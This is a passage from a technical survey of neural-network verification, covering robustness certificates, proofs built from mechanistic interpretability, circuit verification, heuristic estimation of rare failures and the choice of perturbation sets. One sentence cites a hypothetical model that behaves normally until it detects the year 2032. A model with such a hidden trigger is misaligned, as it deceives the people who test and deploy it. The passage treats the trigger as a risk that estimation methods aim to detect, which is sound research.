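Reliabilists can accept local robustness certificates without changing their view, because a certificate is evidence about behaviour. Shen uses the term "behaviour certificate" for any evidence that supports a conclusion about what a model does, including mathematical proofs. He suggests rating such evidence from 1 to 5 for correctness and for relevance to the user's contract. He thinks a proof might get 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance, while accuracy on held-out data might get 4 for both.

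Producing a certificate doesn't require understanding the network. Randomised smoothing needs only the ability to run the network at will, which is level 2 access. Most other verifiers also need the weights, but nobody has to know what the weights mean. Shen's levels don't include access where a program can read the whole network but no person understands it.

Unlike a test result, a certificate covers every input in the perturbation set. For the light-or-dark classifier, dividing 14 by 784 proves that no change of less than about 0.018 per pixel can alter the label, which no number of random tests could establish.

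Developers can combine testing with verification. If a network classified 10,000 fresh test inputs correctly and a verifier certified all of them, the 3/n bound would apply to the share of inputs that are misclassified or uncertified. Under the assumptions of Mangal and colleagues' theorem, an attacker who stays within the radius could cause errors on at most about 0.03% of inputs, with 95% confidence. Current networks fall far short of this on colour photographs.

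The combined bound still fails if the inputs shift. Run-time checks avoid this problem but prove only that an answer is stable, so developers still need tests to measure how often stable answers are correct.

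## The view that proofs and understanding should be joined

Nanda and colleagues' account of the modular-addition network came close to a proof, but nobody has proved a limit on how much the neurons it leaves unexplained can change the scores.

Some researchers want to complete such arguments by turning explanations into proofs. They expect an explanation to make a proof shorter, because someone who knows how a network works can rule out many cases at once. They also expect to be able to use the proof to judge the explanation. A proof has to allow for the worst behaviour of everything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation leads to a weak guarantee.

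### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested both expectations on 151 small transformers that differ only in their random seed. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU neurons. On average, the networks answer correctly on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

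The researchers studied one network closely and then confirmed their explanation on the other networks. The attention head gives each number in the sequence a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 40, 38, 12, 5, the 40 gets about 92% of the weight and the 38 gets nearly all the rest. The head then copies what it attends to, so 40 receives the highest score. A number's position hardly matters, and neither does the path that carries the last number directly to the output.

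Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain computation never overestimates a network's accuracy, whatever the network's weights. The second is a run of that computation on a particular network. The computation is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by counting arithmetic operations.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It needs no understanding of the network and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 141 trillion operations. The researchers only had enough compute to do this for sequences up to length four.

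The next proof uses only the facts that the network consists of separate paths and that position hardly matters. Take the sequence 38, 12, 40, 5. Apart from a positive factor, the right answer's lead over a wrong one is a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. The total for this sequence is therefore halfway between the totals for 38, 38, 40, 5 and for 12, 12, 40, 5. If the network gets both of those right, it must get the original sequence right too. The proof accounts for the small effect of position by assuming the worst order. It then needs to check only about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number, with a few variants of each. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the number of values each input can take.

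Shorter proofs use the rest of the mechanism. Since attention depends mainly on the size of a number, a proof can treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and use the worst case for the whole group. It can also bound the direct path and the copying separately, without checking every combination of the two.

Bounding terms separately can be very pessimistic. Suppose one term is 0 when some number y is small and 10 when y is large, and a second term is within 1 of 10 when y is small and within 1 of 0 when y is large. Their sum is never below 9. But the terms' lowest values are 0 and −1, so bounding them separately gives only −1. Gross and colleagues avoid this with what they call the mean+diff trick, which moves the second term's average for each y into the first term. The first term is then always 10 and the remainder is at worst −1, so the bound is 9.

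| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with attention and direct path simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |

### What the numbers support

The cubic proof, which uses only a little understanding of the mechanism, takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Using the rest of the mechanism reduces the number of operations by only a further factor of 16 and loses another 25 points.

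Simplifying the attention and the direct path saved nothing overall, because the researchers still had to multiply out the matrices of the copying step. They suspect they had to do this partly because they don't understand how those matrices do the copying. This fits their claim that nobody understands the parts of a proof that can't be shortened. They also report that shorter proofs leave fewer features of the network unexplained, but 100 of their 102 proof strategies are variants of the sub-cubic one, so this correlation is weaker evidence than it would be from 102 unrelated strategies.

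Gross and colleagues compared networks to test whether a proof can be used to measure the quality of an explanation. Some of their proofs replace a network's table of attention scores with a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", and bound the worst-case effect of the remainder. These proofs established higher accuracy for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern explained 41% of the variation in the accuracy established.

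The grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The mean+diff trick doubled the proven accuracy, from 34.9% to 70.2%, without changing the explanation of the mechanism. So although a high bound is good evidence for an explanation, a low bound may only mean that whoever wrote the proof combined its parts poorly.

Firms that retrain their networks can reuse the mathematical argument, because it holds for any weights. The researchers ran the same computation on all 151 networks, and the standard deviation of the cubic bound was less than a point. A retrained network needs a new run of the program, which takes 34 million operations, but it needs new analysis only if the bound turns out to be poor.

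These theorems concern average accuracy over all inputs, not local robustness. A network proven right on 95.3% of sequences may still be wrong on nearly 800,000 others, and an attacker who finds one can use it every time. There is also no perturbation set, since changing a 12 to a 50 in the sequence above should change the answer.

### How small errors compound

Gross and colleagues wanted to shorten the proofs further by simplifying each matrix behind the attention table before multiplying them. Each simplification leaves out only a small remainder, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proven accuracy became trivial.

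For example, suppose that 32 independent errors of equal size add up at each of four steps. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 32 times a single error. Usually they partly cancel, and the total is nearer √32, or about 5.7, times a single error. A worst-case bound is then about 5.7 times too high after one step and about 1,000 times too high after four.

Proving a tighter bound requires showing that the errors cancel. Multiplying out the matrices would show this, but the simplification was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If they are right, the obstacle would get worse with depth. Their networks have only one layer, while large language models have dozens.

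### Verifying a circuit over a region

Robustness verifiers can also check explanations. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating the rest of the network on a few inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that the circuit matches the network on every input in a region.

Suppose a network computes 2 × ReLU(x) + 5 × ReLU(y), and a proposed circuit keeps the first neuron and sets the second to zero. The network and the circuit agree exactly at the input x = 1, y = 0. Within an l-infinity radius of 0.1 around that input, however, y can reach 0.1 and the outputs can differ by 0.5. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.4 would therefore reject the circuit, even though it would pass a test at the original input.

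The first of their three guarantees is agreement of this kind, within a stated tolerance, for every input in the region. To check it, Hadad and colleagues join the network to a copy in which everything outside the circuit has a fixed value, and give both the same input. They then use α,β-CROWN to search the region for an input where the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. The verifier treats the pair as one larger network, so bound propagation and branch and bound work as usual.

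The second guarantee, robustness to patching, concerns the values given to the neurons outside the circuit. Setting them to zero is arbitrary, and they may never all be zero together in normal use. The verifier therefore lets the circuit process one picture while the other neurons take their values from any other picture in the region, and checks that the output stays within the tolerance.

The third guarantee is minimality, since a circuit that contains the whole network would always agree with it and explain nothing. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the different kinds with six components, whose outputs the network combines by XOR (the result is 1 if an odd number of them are 1):

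v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, v6 = 0.

The duplicates cancel, so the network returns x2. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} also returns x2, and removing any one component breaks it. But removing v2 and v3 together does not, so a search that removes one component at a time stops too early. The circuit {v2, v4} is minimal in a stronger sense, because no smaller part of it works, but {v1} also works and has only one component.

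The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} both reproduce the network perfectly but share no components. Proving that a circuit agrees with the network, and even that it has no superfluous parts, therefore doesn't establish that it is the only correct explanation.

Hadad and colleagues show that removing components one at a time reaches the stronger kind of minimality if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. They also prove that, under some conditions, circuits with both of the other guarantees have this property. The XOR circuits lack it, since adding v2 to {v1} gives a wrong output.

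### Results on small networks

In the main experiment, each circuit had to match the network around three pictures of the same class. For the runway network, which estimates a position rather than a class, the three pictures were ones on which the network was accurate. The researchers compared circuits chosen by testing on the pictures themselves with circuits for which the verifier approved every removal.

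| Network | Components | Radius | Tested circuits: average size | Tested circuits that hold over the region | Verified circuits: average size | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
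| Runway images | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits hold over the region by construction, since the search removes a component only when the verifier can confirm that the circuit still holds without it. The more informative result is that, in every network, more than half of the tested circuits failed, although they matched on the pictures used to find them. Adding an average of one to three components was enough to repair them.

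For classifiers, the proof of agreement covers only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. Another class could therefore score higher in the circuit without violating the guarantee. Hadad and colleagues also ran a version that requires the predicted class to stay the same, which is closer to what a user would want.

Larger regions produce larger circuits, which are less useful as explanations. At a radius of 0.05, the average verified circuit for digits contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Requiring robustness to patching did not enlarge circuits in a separate test on CIFAR-10, where they kept about 65 of the 72 filters with or without the requirement.

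This work supports only half of the case for joining proof and understanding. The verifier evaluates the circuit, but the circuit doesn't shorten any proof, because the verifier has to analyse both the whole network and a copy of part of it. Someone who wanted only a robustness certificate would do better to verify the network alone.

### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit also depends on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of this problem. In one, Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in language models could change markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts for the same behaviour. If a circuit for "dog" depends on which dog pictures were collected, it may reflect those pictures more than the network.

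Anani and colleagues address this by applying the idea behind randomised smoothing to the set of examples instead of to a picture. They delete each example with probability 0.6, run an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a neuron in the certified circuit if they can be confident that its probability of selection is above 95%. They exclude it if its probability of being left out is above 95%, and otherwise abstain, which also keeps it out of the circuit.

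The certificate holds because an example can influence only the 40% of runs that keep it. Replacing one example therefore lowers a neuron's share of the votes by at most 40 points, from above 95% to above 55%, and the majority still includes the neuron. With two replacements, 64% of runs contain at least one changed example, so the share could fall to 31% and the majority could reverse. The certificates in their experiments therefore cover only a single added, removed or replaced example.

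The calculation guarantees only that the majority vote on each certified neuron stays the same. Anani and colleagues claim slightly more, that the certified circuit stays unchanged. But a neuron whose share of the vote fell from 96% to 56% would no longer pass the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain on it.

The method needs only the access to the network's internals that the circuit-finding method already uses, so it works on much larger networks than Hadad and colleagues could verify. Anani and colleagues applied it to ResNet-101, a standard image classifier with 101 layers, and found circuits for 100 classes of photographs. They switched off everything outside each circuit and measured how often the remaining network recognised pictures of that class. With the best of three scoring methods, certified circuits reached 96%, uncertified ones 86% and the full network 81%.

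The differences were larger on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs. The certified circuits reached 94% there, the uncertified ones 62% and the full network 9%. The paper's headline gain of 91% is a relative increase, from 19% to 37%, measured with a different scoring method.

These accuracies are easy to misread because the test gives each circuit only pictures of its own class. A circuit that answered "dog" to everything would score 100% on dogs. Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits do worse than uncertified ones on pictures of other classes, and they take this as a sign that the circuits are specific to their class. Circuits biased towards one answer would produce the same result. On ImageNet-A, a circuit that is right on 94% of pictures cannot be faithful to a network that is right on 9%, because a faithful explanation would reproduce the network's mistakes.

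The evidence on stability is more convincing. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on images from other datasets, certified circuits generally overlapped more with their original versions than uncertified circuits did. The exception was ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely for both. Stable circuits can still be wrong, and other researchers have documented explanations that look faithful on the original data but fail on other data.

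### The objection that proof is too strict

The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems, argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. The centre helped to fund Gross and colleagues' work, which it considers a useful starting point for a different approach.

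Its objection generalises the problem of compounding errors. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that contribute nothing to the behaviour in question. These interactions usually have no pattern and roughly cancel, but proving that something has no pattern is very hard. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it.

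People still have good reason to expect it, because nobody has found any structure in the digits, and without structure each digit should appear equally often. A heuristic explanation similarly assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated except where someone has identified a relation, and gives the best estimate on that basis. The estimate changes if someone later finds more structure.

The Alignment Research Center points out that researchers already reason in this way about circuits. When they find that a neuron for simple curves feeds a neuron for more complex ones, they assume without proof that no third neuron cancels the effect. The centre also produced a heuristic explanation for one of the networks that return the largest number. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimate is much closer to the true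 accuracy than the proofs' bounds are.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

Without a proof, there has to be some other way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. The centre proposes surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a behaviour still is once somebody has explained it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first part counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour would be by chance, given only the explanation. The first corresponds roughly to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of its bound. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads, so they can be added.

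The centre's example is a logic circuit with 8 inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each made of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss, so the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

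A first explanation is that the final gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR of two random inputs is TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now carries log2(1/0.75), or 0.415, bits of surprise. The total is

1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits.

A second explanation adds a pattern in the NOT gates. Every connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, which cost 15 more bits. The pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, with a correlation of −0.125 at the final gate. Both halves are then FALSE with probability (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.21875, so the output is TRUE with probability 0.78125, and the total is

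16 + 256 × log2(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

The third explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is then the negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so nothing about the output is surprising, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

Only the last explanation is a proof. The centre doesn't expect such a search to end in a proof for every behaviour. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, for instance, treating the output as random would probably be the best anyone could do.

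The example also suggests why good explanations may be hard to find automatically. The centre hopes to find them by gradient descent on the total surprise. The final answer requires the pattern in the NOT gates, but on its own that pattern lowers the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit, so a search guided by immediate improvement gets almost no signal to keep it.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

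In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. The goal is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same length of time.

The main motive for joining proofs and understanding is concern about rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, which random tests would probably miss. Understanding the structure behind a failure can make its probability easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. Multiplying gives a probability of 10^−18. Estimating the three chances separately takes a few million samples, while observing the catastrophe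 itself would take about 10^18.

The explanations behind such estimates may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. Only an algorithm would need to read them. This loses part of the original appeal of understanding, because no engineer could look at the explanation and notice something odd.

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the first strong result for networks with several layers, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output of networks with random weights over Gaussian inputs. For a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, a formula gives the exact average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.006.

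No exact formula is practical in deeper layers, so Wu and colleagues describe the values in each layer by their averages, the relations between pairs of values, and a limited number of quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. They carry this description from layer to layer and ignore finer detail, which they assume has no important structure.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. A one-in-a-million event would almost certainly not appear in a sample of 10,000 inputs, but with the same amount of computation, the method sometimes estimated probabilities that low with an error below 30%.

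Assuming no further structure is reasonable for random weights, but training adds structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the method would need extra information about which fine details matter in a trained network, and that finding this information will be much harder. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the research programme an ambitious bet.

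### Bounded claims and revisable estimates

Hadad and colleagues' work suggests a reply to the objection that proof is too strict. A guarantee can cover every input in a small region without covering the whole input space. Within such a region, many ReLUs never change state, and a verifier can check the others case by case. It only has to prove that no input in the region violates the claim, not that the network lacks structure in general.

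The reply works for the networks in their experiments, the largest of which has 72 filters. Hadad and colleagues concede that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, but expect their method to apply more widely as verifiers improve. A faster verifier would not remove the other difficulty, which is that circuits valid over larger regions contain nearly the whole network. Gross and colleagues are more willing to compromise, and suggest that replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates might solve the problem of compounding errors.

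That would give up several things. A correct proof stays correct whatever anyone discovers later, but the accuracy of an estimate depends on how well someone has searched for the relevant structure. Suppose the three conditions for a catastrophe are slightly related, and one input in a billion triggers all of them together. The true probability is then at least 10^−9, a billion times the estimate. The few million samples used to measure each condition would probably not reveal the connection, and the estimate would give no sign that it was missing.

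An estimate can also be too high or too low. After the second explanation of the logic circuit, the best guess was that it returns TRUE for 78% of inputs, though the correct figure is 100%. That error was on the cautious side, but a user can't know this in advance. The proven bounds for the largest of four numbers are often far too low, and never too high.

Heuristic explanations fall furthest short of proofs when an attacker chooses the inputs, because they assume that unexplained errors mostly cancel, and an attacker searches for inputs on which those errors add up. A network is not locally robust if even one nearby picture changes its label, so a correct estimate that fewer than one in a million do would not establish robustness. Such estimates could be much better evidence about rare failures than testing, but they cannot replace a certificate against an adversary.

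## Which inputs should count as similar

A certificate protects against an adversary only if the adversary's changes fall inside the perturbation set. The set also has to exclude changes that should alter the answer, because a network that ignores those changes is making mistakes. Most certificates use a ball under a standard norm, and critics argue that such balls leave out changes an adversary could make and include changes that should alter the answer.

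### Attackers who ignore the ball

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can get past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, since the viewers don't mind. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to stay close to an original. The easiest way to make a car miss a stop sign is to put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

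Norm balls also exclude changes that hardly matter to people. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is usually a large change under every norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within its l-infinity radius of 0.3. They changed only background pixels away from the strokes, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero, though the digits were still readable. A larger ball would not help, because one that contained these pictures would also contain pictures of other digits.

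Mangal and colleagues defend norm balls but acknowledge the objection that they also assume too powerful an attacker. To reach every point in an l-infinity ball, an attacker must be able to set each pixel separately, which requires complete control of the input. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls one part of the picture and has little influence over the rest. A developer may therefore give up accuracy to guard against changes that nobody can make.

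### When the right answer changes inside the ball

A ball can also contain pictures that deserve a different label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such pictures from MNIST digits. Their program took a test digit, looked for a similar training picture of another digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

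They then showed the results, mixed with unaltered digits, to 40 people. They counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture agreed on a new label.

| Allowed change | Label changed, made by program | Label changed, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l-infinity, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| l-0, about 25 pixels on average | 55% | |

One network they tested had a certified accuracy of 87% at an l-infinity radius of 0.4. On the 100 pictures the program made at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. It agreed with them on 12% of the handmade pictures, about as often as random guessing would.

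The certificates were correct, but Mangal and colleagues' theorem about test sets assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. That assumption fails here, so the 87% is not a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

A larger certified radius can then be a defect. In a simplified version of an example by Tramèr and colleagues, each input consists of two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label for 99% of the inputs in the dataset. A classifier that uses the first number is always right and is robust at any l-infinity radius below 0.5. One that uses the second is right 99% of the time and is robust at any radius below 1.

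At a radius of 0.9, the second classifier has a certified accuracy of 99% and the first has zero. But an attacker with that radius can change the true label by moving the first number from 0.5 to −0.4, and the second classifier's prediction will stay the same. Anyone who ranked the two by certified accuracy at 0.9 would choose the worse one. MNIST also has a feature of this kind: the count of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 and is robust to changes of 0.4.

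At a radius of 0.5, a uniformly grey picture is within that distance of every other picture, so no classifier can be robust at two pictures with different labels.

This is strong evidence against certifying digits at 0.4, but weaker evidence about photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which l-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. The usual certified radii for CIFAR-10, 2/255 and 8/255, are smaller. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem on photographs once networks can be robust at larger radii.

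### Counterexamples that are not mistakes

A ball can also make a network look worse than it is. If a 0 resembles a 6, a tiny change may switch the network's answer from one to the other. The verifier reports this as a counterexample even though both answers are reasonable.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on about 1,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with l-infinity radii of 0.03 and 0.05. Since no expert could inspect thousands of counterexamples, they used a panel of other networks to judge them. They treated the tested network's new answer as reasonable if at least three of the nine panel networks for MNIST, or four of the thirteen for CIFAR-10, gave the same answer.

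For one digit network at a radius of 0.03, the panel accepted 48 of 695 counterexamples, or 6.9%. For one photograph network, it accepted 12 of 615, or 2%. The researchers checked these verdicts by eye and overturned 57 of the 695 for digits. After the corrections, 79 of the digit counterexamples (11.4%) and 35 of the photograph ones (5.7%) counted as reasonable answers. The paper gives 12.86% for digits, which does not match its counts.

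Afzal and colleagues conclude that local robustness can be too conservative, so that verifiers fail to approve networks an expert would trust. Their figures support only a mild version of this claim, because nearly nine in ten of the digit counterexamples were real mistakes. When they accepted any label the panel considered reasonable for the original picture, the number of certified pictures rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993.

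### Rotations and lighting

Verifiers can also handle sets other than norm balls. A rotation, for example, depends only on its angle, so a verifier can limit the angle to a range and bound the values each pixel can take.

In a black picture of 25 by 25 pixels, a white vertical line one pixel wide runs through the centre. To rotate the picture by 5 degrees, a program takes each pixel of the new picture, rotates its position back into the original, and averages the nearest original pixels, giving closer ones more weight. For a pixel on the line six rows above the centre, the position moves sideways by 6 × sin 5°, or 0.52 of a pixel, so the pixel's brightness falls from 1 to 0.48. At the top of the line, twelve rows up, the position moves by 1.05 pixels and lands entirely in the black area, so the brightness falls from 1 to 0.

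The smallest l-infinity ball around the original that contains the rotated picture therefore has a radius of 1, and it contains every possible picture. The smallest such l-2 ball has a radius of about 4.4, so it also contains pictures with 19 of the line's 25 pixels erased. The rotation changes about 50 pixels, so an l-0 attacker allowed to change that many could erase the whole line and draw another. No useful network could be robust throughout any of these balls.

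Suppose a verifier has to cover every angle from 0 to 5 degrees. As the pixel six rows up darkens from 1 to 0.48, the neighbour that the line moves towards brightens from 0 to 0.53, so their sum stays very close to 1. Interval bounds limit each pixel separately, which allows the sum to be as low as 0.48. If the network detects the line by adding the two pixels, the proof may fail.

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, deal with this by splitting the range of angles and certifying each piece separately. With ten pieces of half a degree, interval bounds keep the sum above about 0.95. This takes many more bounds, but the rotated positions and averaging weights are the same for all pictures of a given size, so a GPU can compute them once and reuse them. Their verifier was 60 to 42,600 times faster than the best earlier one, which made it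 fast enough for certified training. At each training step, they used a randomly chosen short range of angles.

DeepG, a verifier from 2019, instead places each pixel's brightness between two straight lines that depend on the angle. These bounds are tight in the example, where the brightness six rows up is within 0.001 of 1 − 0.1046θ, with θ in degrees. DeepG samples some angles, fits a line below the sampled values, and then lowers the line so that it also stays below the brightness at the angles in between. If the gap between the brightness and the line can change by at most 0.1 per degree, and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, lowering the line by 0.005 is enough.

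Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a GPU can evaluate in parallel, making the method up to 526 times faster. The researchers, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

Lighting is simpler. Changing contrast by α and brightness by β turns a pixel value x into (1 + α)x + β, clipped to the range 0 to 1. If α can vary by 0.1 and β by 0.05 in either direction, a pixel of 0.8 can end up anywhere between 0.67 and 0.93. An l-infinity ball would need a radius of 0.15 to cover the same changes to a white pixel. That is nearly five times 8/255, a radius at which certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already low.

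Splitting takes much more computation when transformations are combined, because the number of cases multiplies. Splitting the ranges of angle, scale, horizontal shift and vertical shift into ten pieces each gives 10,000 cases. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) nevertheless measured how robust popular ImageNet networks are to all of these transformations together.

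Rotations remain a practical concern for much larger models. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) used pictures rotated by 10 to 90 degrees to test models that take both pictures and text. GPT-5.2 recognised 97.9% of the positive cases among photographs and 91.6% among sketches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 89.4% and 80.7%. These are test results, and nobody has certified such models against rotation.

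### A few pixels, or a patch

Some attackers can change a small part of a picture as much as they like. An attacker who may change any five pixels of a 28-by-28 picture can choose them in about 2.4 trillion ways. A linear lower bound on the margin avoids checking each choice. Suppose the bound is 1.2 minus a contribution from each changed pixel, and the five largest possible contributions are 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. These add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.2 whichever pixels the attacker chooses.

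In practice this bound is often too loose, because the limits on the inner neurons also have to allow for any choice of pixels. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) therefore split the problem by where the changed pixels are, for example by requiring at least two of them to lie in a certain group. They tested 11 small networks on 100 pictures each. After they left out pictures that an attack could already break by changing five pixels, 740 cases remained. Their verifier certified 641 of these, and the best earlier one certified 375. Counting all 1,100 cases, the average certified accuracy was 58%. For CIFAR-10, they tried only ten pictures with three changed pixels, and certified four.

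A patch is a block of neighbouring pixels, such as a sticker on a sign. In 2020, Levine and Feizi published a simple way to certify predictions against patches. For a 32-by-32-pixel picture, the system classifies 32 versions, each showing only a vertical band four pixels wide, and takes a vote. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the bands. If "dog" wins by 25 votes to 7, the patch can at worst make it 17 to 15, so the answer stays the same wherever the patch is and whatever it shows. Unlike randomised smoothing, this method involves no sampling, so the certificate has no error probability. Deng and colleagues note that defences that hide parts of the input give strong certificates but require considerably more computation for each prediction.

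Patches address both parts of the objection to norm balls better than most sets do, because the attacker can make an obvious change without controlling the rest of the image. But a patch certificate gives no guarantee when a bag covers the whole sign.

### Similar people

Similarity can also be a moral question. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a fair system should treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the task at hand, and let D measure how different their chances of each outcome are. The condition, known as individual fairness, is

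D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where M is the system. If two loan applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most 5 percentage points. This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1.

For a network that makes yes-or-no decisions, one can treat fairness as local robustness, where the perturbation set contains everyone similar to a given applicant. Suppose a lender counts two applicants as similar if their incomes differ by at most $1,000, whatever their sex. If changing the recorded sex can lower the margin by at most 0.3, and losing $1,000 of income can lower it by at most 0.05, then every applicant with a margin above 0.35 is certified to get the same decision as all similar applicants.

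Later work applied the standard tools to this problem. In 2020, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to turn each person's data into a list of numbers, so that similar people's lists provably lie within a small l-infinity ball. An ordinary verifier can then certify the classifier that takes the list as input. Yeom and Fredrikson used randomised smoothing for the same purpose.

These methods need a distance that measures how similar two people are, and Dwork and colleagues recognised that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of their proposal. If the set of similar inputs varies only the recorded ethnic group, a network that discriminates by postcode can still pass. If it varies the postcode too, an insurer's network can no longer use postcode to account for flood risk. People have to decide which definition is fair, since a verifier can check a network against either.

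### Letting a network judge similarity

Instead of choosing a formula for distance, one can learn the distance from data. A learned perceptual distance usually runs both pictures through a trained network and compares the activations. On ordinary pictures, such distances can match people's judgements of similarity better than pixel-by-pixel norms do.

Mangal and colleagues object that this relies on one opaque network to assess another. An attacker might find a picture that looks unchanged to a person but that the similarity network rates as very different from the original. The picture would then fall outside the perturbation set, and the classifier could misclassify it despite having a certificate. The similarity network can also wrongly rate a 5 as similar to a 3, in which case the certificate would require the classifier to call both a 3.

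A proof can be sound for the distance that the judge computes, so Mangal and colleagues go too far when they conclude that any certificate based on such a judge is unsound. The weakness is that this distance may not match what people see. Making the judge Lipschitz-bounded would limit how much an attacker could change its verdicts, but would not ensure that they were right without an attack. The networks on Afzal and colleagues' panel, for instance, gave the wrong verdict on about 8% of the digit counterexamples.

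Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A distance is perfect in their sense if any two inputs with the same true label are closer together than any two with different labels. Given such a distance, one could classify every input correctly by keeping a single example of each class and giving each new input the label of its nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives a perfect distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

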